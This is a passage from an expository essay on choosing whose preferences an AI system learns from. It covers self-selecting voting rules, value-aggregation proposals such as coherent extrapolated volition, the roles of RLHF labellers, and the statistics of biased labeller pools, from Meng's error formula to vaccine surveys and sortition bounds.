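Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, so the original five choose the frank assistant. The Borda count gives an option four points for each first place, three for each second, two for each third and one for each last. The balanced assistant gets 17 points and the frank one 14, so the balanced assistant wins under Borda. Suppose the five then use plurality rule to choose between the two rules. Three of them prefer the frank assistant and therefore plurality rule, and the other two prefer Borda. Plurality rule wins 3–2 and so passes its test.

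When the newcomers join, plurality rule still selects the frank assistant, which has three first places. Borda still selects the balanced one, now by 23 points to 16. But both newcomers prefer balanced to frank, so when the seven use plurality rule to choose between the rules, Borda wins 4–3, even though none of the original five has changed their mind. If those five were a self-selected pool, they could truthfully report that plurality rule had won a vote held under plurality rule, although it would lose the same vote in the wider group.

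Koray proved that dictatorships are the only *unanimous* and *neutral* rules that always pass the test, meaning that they select themselves from every finite set of neutral rules, whatever people's preferences. A rule is unanimous if it picks any option that everyone ranks first, and neutral if it ignores the options' names. A dictatorship passes because the dictator's top-ranked rule is the one that always gives him his favourite option.

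In any case, passing is weak evidence that a rule is good. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) points out that a rule that always picks a particular person's worst option also passes, because she likes no other rule less, so it picks itself. In the paper's example of a failure, two of three voters have the same ranking, and the Borda count selects a compromise that all three rank second. The two who agree would get their first choice if one of them were dictator, so when the group uses the Borda count to choose between the two rules, dictatorship wins.

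Koray and Slinko also argue that the original test is too severe, because it compares a rule with alternatives that no society would adopt. They show that some rules other than dictatorship pass if a constitution excludes inefficient rules. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves another exception, for cases where preferences always produce an option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Choosing that option is then the only rule that passes while being unanimous, neutral and equally responsive to every voter. This seems a good argument for majority rule, but it doesn't help decide who should vote. In the example, the rule passes the test in both groups, but it chooses the frank assistant among the original five, where that assistant beats each of the others 3–2, and the balanced assistant among the seven, where that one beats all its rivals.

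Preference utilitarianism passes the test in every group. Koray's theorem doesn't apply to it, because the theorem covers rules that use only rankings, and the utilitarian sum uses how strongly people hold their preferences. The utilitarian sum picks the outcome with the largest total value, so if each person values a rule exactly as much as the outcome it produces, it also picks itself when the group chooses among rules.

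The same reasoning lets a group confirm its own membership. In the example of the teacher who wants to cycle to his students, suppose that only two people count so far: the teacher, who prefers cycling with strength 4, and a student who opposes it with strength 3. Their total for cycling is 1. They use this total to decide whether to count a second student, who opposes cycling with strength 2. Including her would change the decision to driving and lose them that 1, so they leave her out. If all three had counted from the beginning, they would have kept her in by the same method. The teacher and the first student might still include her if they cared about her enough, but her inclusion would then depend on their sympathy.

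### Rules that a group would not vote to replace

Groups often have to choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) models this choice by giving each person a probability of favouring change over the status quo in a future vote. A rule is the number of votes, $s$, needed for change. It is *self-stable* if, for every alternative rule, fewer than $s$ people would prefer the alternative.

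When everyone has the same probability of favouring change, majority rule is self-stable, even if that probability is only 1%. However the group splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side. On the rare occasions when most of the others want change, she probably wants it too, so even a group this conservative would not demand more than a majority.

Six reformers, each with a 99% chance of favouring change, would keep majority rule, which for them means four votes out of six. If four conservatives join, each with a 1% chance of favouring change, a majority becomes six votes out of ten, and the reformers would prefer to require only four. When exactly four people want change, nearly all of them are probably reformers, so each reformer has almost a two-thirds chance of being one of the four. The six reformers have just enough votes to replace majority rule. The lower requirement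 wouldn't last either, because the four conservatives could then vote to raise it. Only requirements of seven or eight votes are self-stable in the wider group.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. Barbera and Jackson describe five voters who would keep switching the requirement between two votes and three. A group can avoid this by using a separate rule for amendments. Majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity required to change it, is self-stable in every group. California's arrangement was less stable. School bonds needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and in 2000, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%.

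None of this shows that a stable rule is a good one. Barbera and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions last, not which are better, and if changing a rule required unanimity, even a bad rule would survive until every voter agreed to replace it. Their model also assumes a fixed population of voters, which they list as a simplification, and Koray and Slinko hold the society fixed while varying the options. Because both theories take the voters as given, a developer can use them to work out whether a pool would keep its rule, but not whether the pool contains the right people.

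### Whose values a machine should learn

Seth Baum brought these questions to AI in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He argued that designers who want a system to follow society's views have to make three sets of decisions, about standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). He thought designers must make these decisions at the outset and cannot leave them to the AI. If a developer tells a system to survey people about who should count, she has already decided which people it will survey.

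The three decisions also affect one another. A developer who measures preferences by asking people to compare written replies excludes everyone who can't read, even if her policy gives them standing. Two of the faults from the original example, a bad sample and answers that don't express preferences, are measurement problems in Baum's sense.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to get a moral standard out of a group's own behaviour in *Eigenmorality* (2014). His starting point was that a moral person cooperates with other moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This sounds circular, but Google's original method for ranking web pages relied on a similar circle, in which a page is important if important pages link to it, and mathematicians can solve such problems. Let $C_{ij}$ be +1 if person $i$ cooperates with person $j$ and −1 if she refuses. The moral scores $m_i$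 then satisfy

$$\lambda m_i = \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij} m_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive scaling factor, the same for everyone. A person's score goes up when she cooperates with people who have positive scores or refuses people who have negative ones.

Suppose seven people cooperate with each other but refuse to deal with another three, who also cooperate only among themselves. Giving each of the seven a score of +1 and each of the three −1 solves the equations with $\lambda = 9$. For one of the seven, the six colleagues contribute 6 and the three refusals contribute 3. But the equations work equally well with the signs reversed, which would make the three moral instead of the seven. Choosing between the two solutions requires an extra convention, such as giving the larger side the positive scores. If the seven had been left off the list, the three would have scored +1 under the same convention.

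Aaronson accepted that no method of aggregating preferences can cope with a society whose values are inverted, such as Nazi Germany. One reply is that eigenmorality has an advantage over methods that measure opinions, because it measures cooperation. A society that kills its minorities refuses cooperation on a huge scale, and an observer can record this whatever the society's members believe. But the observer has to include the victims among the people scored and use a definition of cooperation that the killers did not choose. She also has to judge the refusals, because the majority's high scores come partly from refusing to cooperate with people who score badly.

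Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, relies less on what people currently think. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Someone has to choose whose minds the AI extrapolates from, and Yudkowsky wanted to start with all living humans, weighted equally.

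Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought the programmers should start with their own minds. They argued that if a programmer cares about other people, her own extrapolated wishes will reflect that concern, so she has no reason to add anyone else's unless someone forces her to. Another proposal gave more weight to politically powerful groups, whose cooperation the project might need. Yudkowsky rejected unequal weights. He thought including everybody was fair and more likely to turn out well than relying on his own extrapolated wishes. Equal weights create a different problem if software copies of a person count as people, because anyone who could make a million copies of himself before the count would have a million times the influence.

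Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggested starting with the adults alive when the AI is built and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to add others. He thought it would matter little which human borderline cases were included at the start, because there are relatively few of them. But animals and future people are numerous, and they would be added only if the starting group wanted to include them, just as the second student depended on the teacher and the first student. Extrapolation may make this more likely, since people who knew more about animals might care more about them. If the starting group's values still gave animals no weight after reflection, the procedure would exclude them without treating that as an error.

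Yudkowsky's two reasons for including everyone can have different implications for a smaller pool. One is that other minds can correct one person's mistakes, and a few thousand varied people might do that almost as well as all of humanity. The other is that everyone has a right to be included, in which case leaving people out wrongs them even when the result stays the same.

### What labellers are for

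Developers of language models face the same choice when they hire labellers, though they seldom explain their reason for consulting them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about something, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Or they may represent the public and therefore have authority to decide how the system should behave.

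If labellers are extensions of the designers, the designers want people who will judge as they would, and they may overrule any label they disagree with. Coyne argues that complaints about the demographics of the pool are then misplaced. He puts OpenAI's InstructGPT project in this category, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened labellers for agreement with themselves. Someone could still object that the designers' preferences should not be the ones that count, but hiring different labellers would not answer that objection.

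When labellers supply evidence, who should be in the pool depends on what the evidence is about. A developer checking whether a model's advice on drug doses is correct needs people who know about drugs, and they need not resemble the public. Judging harm may require people with varied experience, because outsiders can fail to anticipate how a decision will hurt a particular group. Coyne therefore recommends diversity over proportional representation in such cases. A group that makes up 1% of the population might deserve far more than 1% of the places if its members notice dangers that others miss.

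When the evidence concerns what a community prefers, developers usually recruit a pool that resembles the community. An unrepresentative pool is then a fault, unless its members are unusually good at judging what other people think, as were the endorsers who correctly reported the views of the assistant's other users. Coyne also advises developers not to use agreement between labellers as a check on quality in this case, because an accurate pool will disagree if the community does.

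An unrepresentative pool does the most damage when labellers have the authority to decide. Coyne compares a pool with that authority to a "mini-legislature", whose right to decide rests only on its being a random and representative selection of the public. If a statistician could predict from 300 volunteers exactly how all 10,000 users would vote, the volunteers' answers would be excellent evidence, but the volunteers would not be the users' representatives, because they chose themselves. Weighting volunteers' answers to match the population might improve a less accurate prediction, but it would not give the volunteers any right to decide.

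Coyne recommends giving labellers different roles for different questions. He would give them authority over whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, but he thinks the choice between an excited tone and a neutral one is mainly for the designers to decide. He argues that the designers have property rights in the model and that other people lack standing on matters of style. The choice between a frank assistant and a cautious one falls between these cases. If it is a matter of style, the 7,000 users who want caution have no claim on the developer. But if frank advice can lead to people losing their jobs, those users and others may have a claim. So the developer must decide who has standing before she chooses a role for her labellers.

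The best objection to Coyne's distinction is that all three roles can seem to reduce to extension. If the designers' own aim is to give users what they want, labellers who extend the designers' judgment must judge by what users want, and a pool that misrepresents users fails by the designers' own standard. Coyne accepts that designers' preferences can refer to other people's, and says that the designers should then recruit as they would for evidence. Authority can also look like extension, because Coyne thinks designers probably have to consent to it. The designers also choose the questions, decide how to combine the answers and can dismiss the labellers. He replies that people with power can give it away, as governments do when they create independent agencies. This comparison works only if something prevents the designers from taking the power back. A government may need new legislation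 to abolish an agency, whereas a company can usually discard a batch of labels without telling anyone.

The distinction is still useful because the labellers' role determines what designers should do when they dislike the pool's answer. If the labellers are extending the designers' judgment, the designers may overrule them. If the labellers supply evidence, the designers should reconsider, and overrule them only with better evidence. If the labellers have authority, the designers should normally comply. Coyne warns against companies that advertise independent or representative judgment but keep control, because responsibility for harmful outputs then appears to shift to the labellers. To judge which role the labellers have, it would be better to check whether the company has ever complied with a result it disliked than to rely on its description of the process.

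Even a company that always complied would need to decide which public its labellers represent. To choose them by lottery, it would need a list of names. A list of the assistant's 10,000 users leaves out the people those users employ, and a list of one country's residents leaves out users abroad. Coyne asks for a pool that represents the general population, but the company would still have to decide who belongs to that population, which is the boundary problem.

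## Statistics of small pools and skewed pools

Suppose the developer has decided that all 10,000 users of her assistant count equally. Her labeller pool can still misrepresent their preferences if it is small, so that luck has a large effect on who is in it, or skewed, meaning that people who want one thing are more likely to take part than people who want another.

### Small random pools

Of the 10,000 users, 3,000 want a frank assistant and 7,000 want a cautious one. If the developer picks 40 by lottery and they all answer, she should expect 12 who want frankness, but the number will vary from one lottery to the next. The chance of getting exactly $k$ is very nearly

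$$\binom{40}{k} \times 0.3^k \times 0.7^{40-k}$$

Summing this over $k$ from 21 to 40 gives about 0.24%, so roughly one lottery in 400 would produce a majority for the frank assistant. The risk falls quickly as the pool grows.

| Size of random pool | Chance of a majority for frankness |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| 20 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 0.24% |
| 100 | less than 0.001% |

It takes more people to estimate what share of a population holds a preference than to find which preference is most common. If 30% of the population wants frankness, the share in a pool of 40 typically misses that figure by about 7 percentage points. Halving the error takes 160 people, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the pool's size.

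A few dozen people are enough to pick the winner here only because every preference has the same strength. The preference-utilitarian sum can require a far larger pool. Suppose instead that 9,900 users mildly prefer frankness, with strength 1, while 100 users would find it crushing and oppose it with strength 150. The total is 9,900 − 15,000 = −5,100, so the rule favours caution. But a random pool of 40 has about a 67% chance of containing none of the 100, in which case it will be unanimous for frankness. Even a random pool of 400 gives the wrong answer about 23% of the time, since it takes at least three of the 100 to outweigh everyone else in it. Nobody has skewed these pools. They are just too small to measure a total that depends on a few people. (Theorists have worked out how large a random panel must be for particular voting rules.)

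### Volunteers

Now suppose the developer invites all 10,000 people to give their opinion instead of holding a lottery. If 10% of the 3,000 who want frankness volunteer (300 people), and 2% of the 7,000 who want caution (140 people), then 68% of the 440 volunteers want the frank assistant.

If she had invited only 1,000 users, chosen at random, she would have expected 30 volunteers who preferred frankness and 14 who preferred caution, which is also 68% for frankness. Inviting people at random doesn't make the pool random if they decide for themselves whether to answer. The usual formula would give her a margin of error of about 14 points with 44 volunteers and 4 points with 440. The true figure of 30% is outside both ranges, and the larger pool only makes her more confident in the wrong answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng summarized this problem as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool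 ourselves" and named it the Big Data Paradox.

### An exact formula for the error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that separates the effect of a pool's size from the effect of its skew. For each user $j$, let $R_j$ be 1 if she takes part and 0 if she doesn't. Let $G_j$ be 1 if she wants frankness and 0 if she wants caution. A bar over a symbol means its average over the whole population, so $\overline{G}$ is the true share who want frankness and $\overline{R}$ is the share who take part, also written $f$. The share of the pool who want frankness is then $\overline{RG}/\overline{R}$, and its error is

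$$\frac{\overline{RG}}{\overline{R}} - \overline{G} = \frac{\overline{RG} - \overline{R}\,\overline{G}}{\overline{R}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The covariance of two quantities is their correlation, $\rho$, times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, because $R$ is always 0 or 1. Writing $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $G$,

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

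The first factor measures how strongly taking part goes with wanting frankness. The second depends only on what share of the population takes part, and it falls to zero when everyone does. The third measures how much the population disagrees. It is 0.46 here but about 15 in the example where 100 users had preferences of strength 150, which is why that total was so hard to measure. The formula is pure algebra, so it holds for any pool, however people came to be in it, provided their recorded answers are their real preferences. If a labeller who wants caution marks the frank reply as better, the formula doesn't separate her mistake from the skew of the pool.

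For the 440 volunteers, $f$ is 0.044 and the correlation is about 0.18, so the error is

$$0.18 \times 4.66 \times 0.46 \approx 0.38$$

This is the gap between 68% and 30%. The correlation can't be very high when so few people take part, so 0.18 is not as weak as it sounds. Even if all 440 volunteers had wanted frankness, it would have been only 0.33.

Meng measures how informative a skewed pool is by its effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate on average. The squared error of the volunteers' estimate is about 0.146, and a random sample of $n$ people has an average squared error of about $0.21/n$. These are equal when $n$ is about 1.4, so the 440 volunteers are about as informative as a random sample of 1.4 people. If the developer only wants to know which assistant has more support, she would do better to ask one random user, who would prefer caution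 70% of the time, than to rely on the volunteers, who would almost always favour frankness.

For yes-or-no questions, the effective sample size depends on the two groups' rates of taking part. If $p$ is the true share who want frankness and $\Delta$ is the difference between the rates, here 10% − 2% = 8%, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left(\frac{f}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Multiplying both rates by the same number scales $f$ and $\Delta$ equally, so the result stays the same. Suppose the developer advertised so well that all 3,000 people who want frankness took part, along with 20% of the others. She would have 4,400 answers, from nearly half the population, but 68% of them would still favour frankness and her pool would still be worth 1.4 people.

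Much smaller differences in response rates matter in larger populations. Meng guessed that all the polls taken late in the 2016 US presidential campaign might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else had answered, those 2.3 million answers would have been about as accurate as 400 from a random sample. The margin of error would have been about 5 percentage points, whereas the usual formula gives 0.06.

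He estimated that difference by comparing a large online survey with the actual results in each state. The correlation between answering the survey and supporting Trump averaged about −0.005, while the correlation between answering and supporting Hillary Clinton was close to zero. He used unweighted answers because he wanted to measure who responds, so his figures probably exaggerate the error in polls that correct for some of the skew.

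Chance produces some correlation in a random sample too, but it shrinks as the population grows, and is typically about 0.01 for 10,000 people. When people choose whether to take part, a larger population does not by itself reduce the correlation. The error of the 440 volunteers is about 18 times the typical error of a random sample of that size. If the assistant had a million users with the same habits, 44,000 would volunteer, and their error would be 179 times the typical error of a random sample of that size.

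The developer can't calculate the correlation from her pool alone, because everyone in it took part. She also needs information about people outside it. She could choose 40 of the 9,560 non-volunteers at random and persuade all of them to answer. About 11 would want frankness, so she would estimate that about 2,600 of all the non-volunteers do. Adding the 300 volunteers who want it gives 2,900, close to the true 3,000. Meng recommends follow-up surveys of this kind where they are feasible. The result may not apply to other questions, because the correlation depends on what the developer asks. The same volunteers might represent users well on whether replies should use bullet points.

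A self-selected pool can be more accurate than a random one if it includes most of the population. Meng compares a survey that invites 1% of a population and gets answers from 60% of them with voluntarily supplied records covering 80% of the population. The records are more accurate unless the correlation between being included and the answer given is at least 26 times as large in the records as in the survey. If the records covered half the population, that threshold would fall to 13 times. Developers of AI systems rarely hear from close to half of the people affected.

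### Weighting

If the developer somehow knew the two rates of taking part, she could undo the skew by *weighting*, that is, counting some pool members more than others so that the pool resembles the population. She divides each group of volunteers by its rate:

$$\frac{300}{0.10} = 3{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{140}{0.02} = 7{,}000$$

Each volunteer who wants frankness counts as 10 users and each who wants caution counts as 50, which makes the estimate exactly right. But the correction needs accurate rates. If she thought that 5% of the cautious group had volunteered, rather than 2%, she would estimate that group at 2,800 users instead of 7,000 and choose the frank assistant. An error of one percentage point matters more when the rate is small. Mistaking 10% for 9% raises the estimate for the first group from 3,000 to 3,333, while mistaking 2% for 1% doubles the estimate for the second to 14,000.

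She is also unlikely to know these rates, because to find out what share of the cautious users volunteered, she would need to know how many cautious users there are. That is the question she is trying to answer. In practice, survey researchers weight by characteristics whose distribution in the population they already know, such as age and sex. In *poststratification*, they divide the population into cells, such as women under 30, and estimate the average answer in each cell from the people in the pool. They then combine the cells according to their true sizes. If cell $j$ contains $N_j$ people and its estimated average is $\hat{y}_j$, the overall estimate is

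$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Suppose 3,400 of the users are under 30, and 2,700 of them want frankness, while only 300 of the 6,600 older users do. Suppose also that 11% of younger users and 1% of older ones volunteer, regardless of what they want from the assistant. The developer then gets 374 younger volunteers, 297 of whom want frankness, and 66 older ones, 3 of whom do. As before, she has 440 volunteers, and 68% of them want frankness. But within each age group, the share who want frankness is the same among volunteers as among all users, at 79% for the younger group and 4.5% for the older. Weighting by age therefore gives the correct total of 2,700 + 300 = 3,000 users who want frankness.

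The method worked because age explained the whole difference in who volunteered. In the other two cases below, 10% of people who want frankness volunteer, compared with 2% of everyone else, regardless of age.

| Who volunteers | Share for frankness among volunteers | After weighting by age | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users volunteer more, whatever they want | 68% | 30% | 30% |
| People who want frankness volunteer more at every age, and most of them are young | 68% | 45% | 30% |
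| People who want frankness volunteer more at every age, and age has nothing to do with taste | 68% | 68% | 30% |

When age is unrelated to taste, the volunteers already match the users' ages, with 34% of them under 30, so weighting by age changes nothing. A developer who checked only ages would think her pool was representative, although it is wrong by 38 points. Meng's version of his formula for divided populations shows why. The error left after weighting is the sum of the errors within each cell, each multiplied by the cell's share of the population. Those errors may cancel out, but in the table they add up.

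Adding more characteristics makes it more plausible that volunteers resemble other people in the same cell, but it leaves fewer volunteers in each cell. Researchers have tried the same kind of correction when training models on labellers' answers, where it also assumes that labellers resemble other people in their cell.

### People who never take part

Weighting can increase the influence of people who rarely take part, but not of people who never do. Weights are calculated by dividing by the participation rate, which is impossible when that rate is zero. Statisticians therefore require *coverage*, meaning that every relevant kind of person has some chance of being in the pool.

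A pool of endorsers fails this requirement by design. Suppose the 300 preference utilitarians among the users all answer, and 180 of them, or 60%, want frankness. Her data would be the same whether the other 9,700 users all wanted caution or all wanted frankness. Without further assumptions, she knows only that the true share is between 1.8% and 98.8%.

She might still try weighting by age. If 200 of her endorsers are under 30 and 100 are older, she can count each younger one 17 times and each older one 66 times, so that the pool matches the users. Suppose 160 of the younger endorsers want frankness, which is almost the same proportion as among all younger users. But 20 of the 100 older endorsers want it, compared with 4.5% of all older users. Perhaps people who take up a demanding moral theory in later life enjoy blunt argument more than others of their age. The weighted estimate is then

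$$\frac{160 \times 17 + 20 \times 66}{10{,}000} \approx 40\%$$

This is better than 60% but still ten points too high, almost entirely because of the older endorsers. Weighting by age would have worked if endorsers and non-endorsers of the same age wanted the same things, but she couldn't tell from the 300 answers whether they did. Deference could also make endorsers' answers differ from their neighbours' even when their tastes are the same.

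Low participation is easier to deal with. If 1% of non-endorsers took part, she would hear from 97 of them. Each would have to represent 100 people, and those 97 might be unusual in other ways, but she would have some direct evidence about the people she had been missing.

### Three surveys of vaccination

People's preferences are hard to check, so the clearest tests of these ideas come from surveys about facts that someone else has counted. In early 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, compared three of these surveys with the CDC's figures from January to May.

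| Survey | Answers | How it found people | Main weighting variables | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations to Facebook users | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with contact details | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size | 14 points |
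| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | Age, gender, race, education, income, region, and party in some waves | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi–Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC's figure. In April, it collected about 250,000 responses a week, but its effective sample size was less than 10. The CDC's counts may be off, but Bradley and colleagues found that a 5% error in them would still leave Delphi–Facebook's estimates 14 to 20 percentage points too high in May.

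Poor weighting explains part of the failure. Delphi–Facebook didn't weight by education, and people with no education beyond high school, who were less likely to be vaccinated, made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of American adults. The Household Pulse weighted by education and race but was still wrong by more than ten points. Its weights varied so much that, even ignoring bias, its 75,000 answers gave only as much precision as about 16,000 equally weighted ones.

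Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, roughly as Delphi–Facebook did. Its overestimate of the vaccination rate grew by one point, to 2 points, while Delphi–Facebook's was 11 at the time. Most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos had recruited people. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had no internet at home. Only 21 of them were in that wave, but leaving them out raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a point.

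About half of the panel members Axios–Ipsos contacted responded. If the panel itself was representative, any skew came from which 1,000 of the 2,000 people chose to respond. With half taking part, the middle factor in Meng's formula is only 1, compared with about 500 for 1,000 people who select themselves from all American adults. The developer could copy this approach by inviting 100 users at random, then paying and reminding them. If 60% of those who want frankness and 50% of the rest answered, she would hear from 18 people who want it and 35 who don't, so 34% of her pool would want frankness. Those 53 people would be far more useful to her than the 440 volunteers.

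Small surveys can be skewed too, and two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC's figure. Axios–Ipsos also worded its question differently, asking whether people knew anyone who had had the vaccine and offering "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, which may account for some of the gap between the surveys. One of the researchers warned in Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* that even random samples can be badly biased by who is willing or able to respond.

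Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two members of the group behind the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They argued that their survey performed well for its intended goals and that Meng's correlation applies to only one goal, estimating a figure for a whole population. The survey was meant to compare places, groups and times, and such comparisons can still be accurate if the bias stays constant.

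The objection is reasonable in principle. If the number of users who want frankness rose from 3,000 to 4,000, the share of the developer's volunteers who want it would rise from 68% to 77%. Those figures would be badly wrong about the level but nearly right about the size of the change. However, the share would also rise to 76% if nobody changed their mind and users who want frankness volunteered at a rate of 15% instead of 10%, and the developer couldn't tell these two situations apart.

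The vaccine data are also evidence against the defence. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The surveys' rankings of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March, but much better by May.

### An election forecast from Xbox users

A very skewed pool can still give accurate results if researchers know enough about the people in it. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, used a poll open to anyone with an Xbox during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

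The first time people took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. These characteristics combine into 176,256 cells, with about two people per cell, too few for a simple average within each cell to be useful. Wang and colleagues instead used multilevel regression, which estimates how each characteristic affects a person's vote and pulls estimates based on few people towards the average. The prediction for an elderly Hispanic woman in Ohio can then draw on the answers of other women, other elderly people and other Ohioans. They weighted each cell by its share of the electorate, using 2008 exit polls of 101,638 people.

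On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share of the two-party vote was 0.6 percentage points off the actual result. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. The method worked even for women over 65, few of whom would be expected to use a games console. It estimated Obama's support among them at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

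This is good evidence that weighting can correct a very large skew, but it comes from one election, and Wang and colleagues published the analysis after the result was known. However, they used only population data available before the vote. Their pool was also large enough to cover groups it underrepresented. Only 7% of it was female, but that was still thousands of women.

Another advantage of the Xbox poll was that it recorded how people had voted in 2008, which is a very good guide to their next vote. Comparing people with the same past vote, party and ideology left much less room for a hidden link between answering the poll and supporting Obama. The vaccine surveys had no information this useful. Neither of the two large ones asked about party, although it was linked both to vaccination and to answering surveys.

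Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox data for party as well as demographics and showed that much of the movement in the polls came from changes in who responded. Democrats and Republicans answered at different rates as the campaign went on, so a poll could move when hardly anyone had changed their mind.

The developer has no past vote on frankness to use, but her usage records may contain something similar, such as how often each user has asked the assistant for blunt criticism. These records cover all 10,000 users, including those who never volunteer, and are probably a better guide than age to what someone wants from an assistant. She could weight her volunteers by them, but she would still be assuming that, among people who ask for blunt criticism equally often, those who volunteer want the same assistant as those who don't. She has no election result to check this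 against, so she would have to get answers from some of the users who didn't volunteer.

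## Theorems on combining preferences from a sample of people

Forty randomly chosen users were almost certain to pick the assistant that most of the 10,000 wanted. Theorists have worked out how far this result extends to choices among many options and to panels of volunteers. They have also found mistakes that developers would make even with a perfect sample.

### Random panels

Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, studied *sortition*, the practice of choosing a panel by lottery, usually with quotas for traits such as age, sex and education. In their model, people and options are points in a space, and the distance between a person and an option measures how badly it suits her. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance to its own members. They divide this option's total distance from the whole population by the smallest such total for any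 option, then average this ratio over the lottery. The panel's *distortion* is the largest value this average can take across all possible arrangements of people and options. It is 1 if the panel always chooses as well as the population could.

Suppose the frank assistant is at 0 on a line, the cautious one is at 1, and each user is at the one she wants. The users' total distance is 7,000 from the frank assistant and 3,000 from the cautious one, so choosing the frank one gives a total about 2.33 times the minimum. A random panel of 40 rarely makes that choice, and its average ratio is below 1.01. The ratio for the 440 volunteers is 2.33 because 68% of them wanted frankness.

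For $m$ options, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that a random panel has a distortion of at most $1+\varepsilon$ if its size is

$$k = O\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where the $O$ leaves out a constant factor. With the constants in their proof, 318 people are enough to stay within 50% of the best total when there are two options, and 630 are enough for a thousand options. The numbers are the same for ten thousand users or ten million. But the proof has to cover every possible arrangement, so its constants are generous. Getting within 10% for two options takes 9,957 people, nearly all of the developer's users, although 40 would do in her case.

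The required panel size doesn't depend on the population size because each person's influence is limited. If the best option and a worse one are a distance $D$ apart, the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route) means that nobody can be more than $D$ closer to one than to the other. The average difference in distance across a random panel therefore approaches the population's average at a rate that depends on the panel's size. With more options, it is more likely that a bad one will look best by chance, but the probability for each bad option shrinks exponentially as the panel grows, so the required panel size grows only logarithmically with the number of options, $m$.

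This bound is consistent with the earlier example, in which 9,900 users mildly preferred frankness, 100 opposed it with strength 150, and a random pool of 400 was wrong about 23% of the time. The pool is just as likely to be wrong in the distance model, but the mistake is small relative to total dissatisfaction. For 100 people to be 150 closer to one assistant than the other, the assistants must be at least 150 apart, so users with only a mild preference must be at least about 75 from both. Those distances make up most of the total dissatisfaction whichever assistant is chosen, so choosing frankness comes out less than 1% worse than choosing caution. The bound therefore offers little reassurance to a developer who cares about those 100 people.

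The developer also has to draw the panel properly at random. If she fixes it in advance, its choice can be nearly five times as bad as the best option. Giving everyone an equal chance of a place reduces this to at most three times, even for a panel of one, whereas a fixed panel would need a quarter of the population to match that. But equal chances alone do not guarantee a distortion close to 1. Suppose half the users write to the assistant on weekdays and half at weekends, and the developer tosses a coin to decide which half to ask. Each user has a 50% chance of joining the 5,000-member panel, but the distortion can still approach 2 if the two halves want different things.

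A properly run lottery can still produce a very bad panel by chance. Caragiannis and colleagues examined Fair Greedy Capture, which forms groups of similar people and picks one person at random from each. Everyone still has an equal chance of selection, and for panels of three or more, no possible panel is more than 127 times worse than the best choice. This guarantee is weak but holds for any population, whereas the worst panel under a plain lottery gets worse as the population grows. The method requires information about how similar people are, which in practice comes from recorded characteristics such as education.

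Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, extended these results to endless ranges of options. An assistant can be more or less frank, for instance, and also more or less formal. If it has $t$ such qualities, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and users care about their distance from the chosen point, a random panel of size

$$k = O\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

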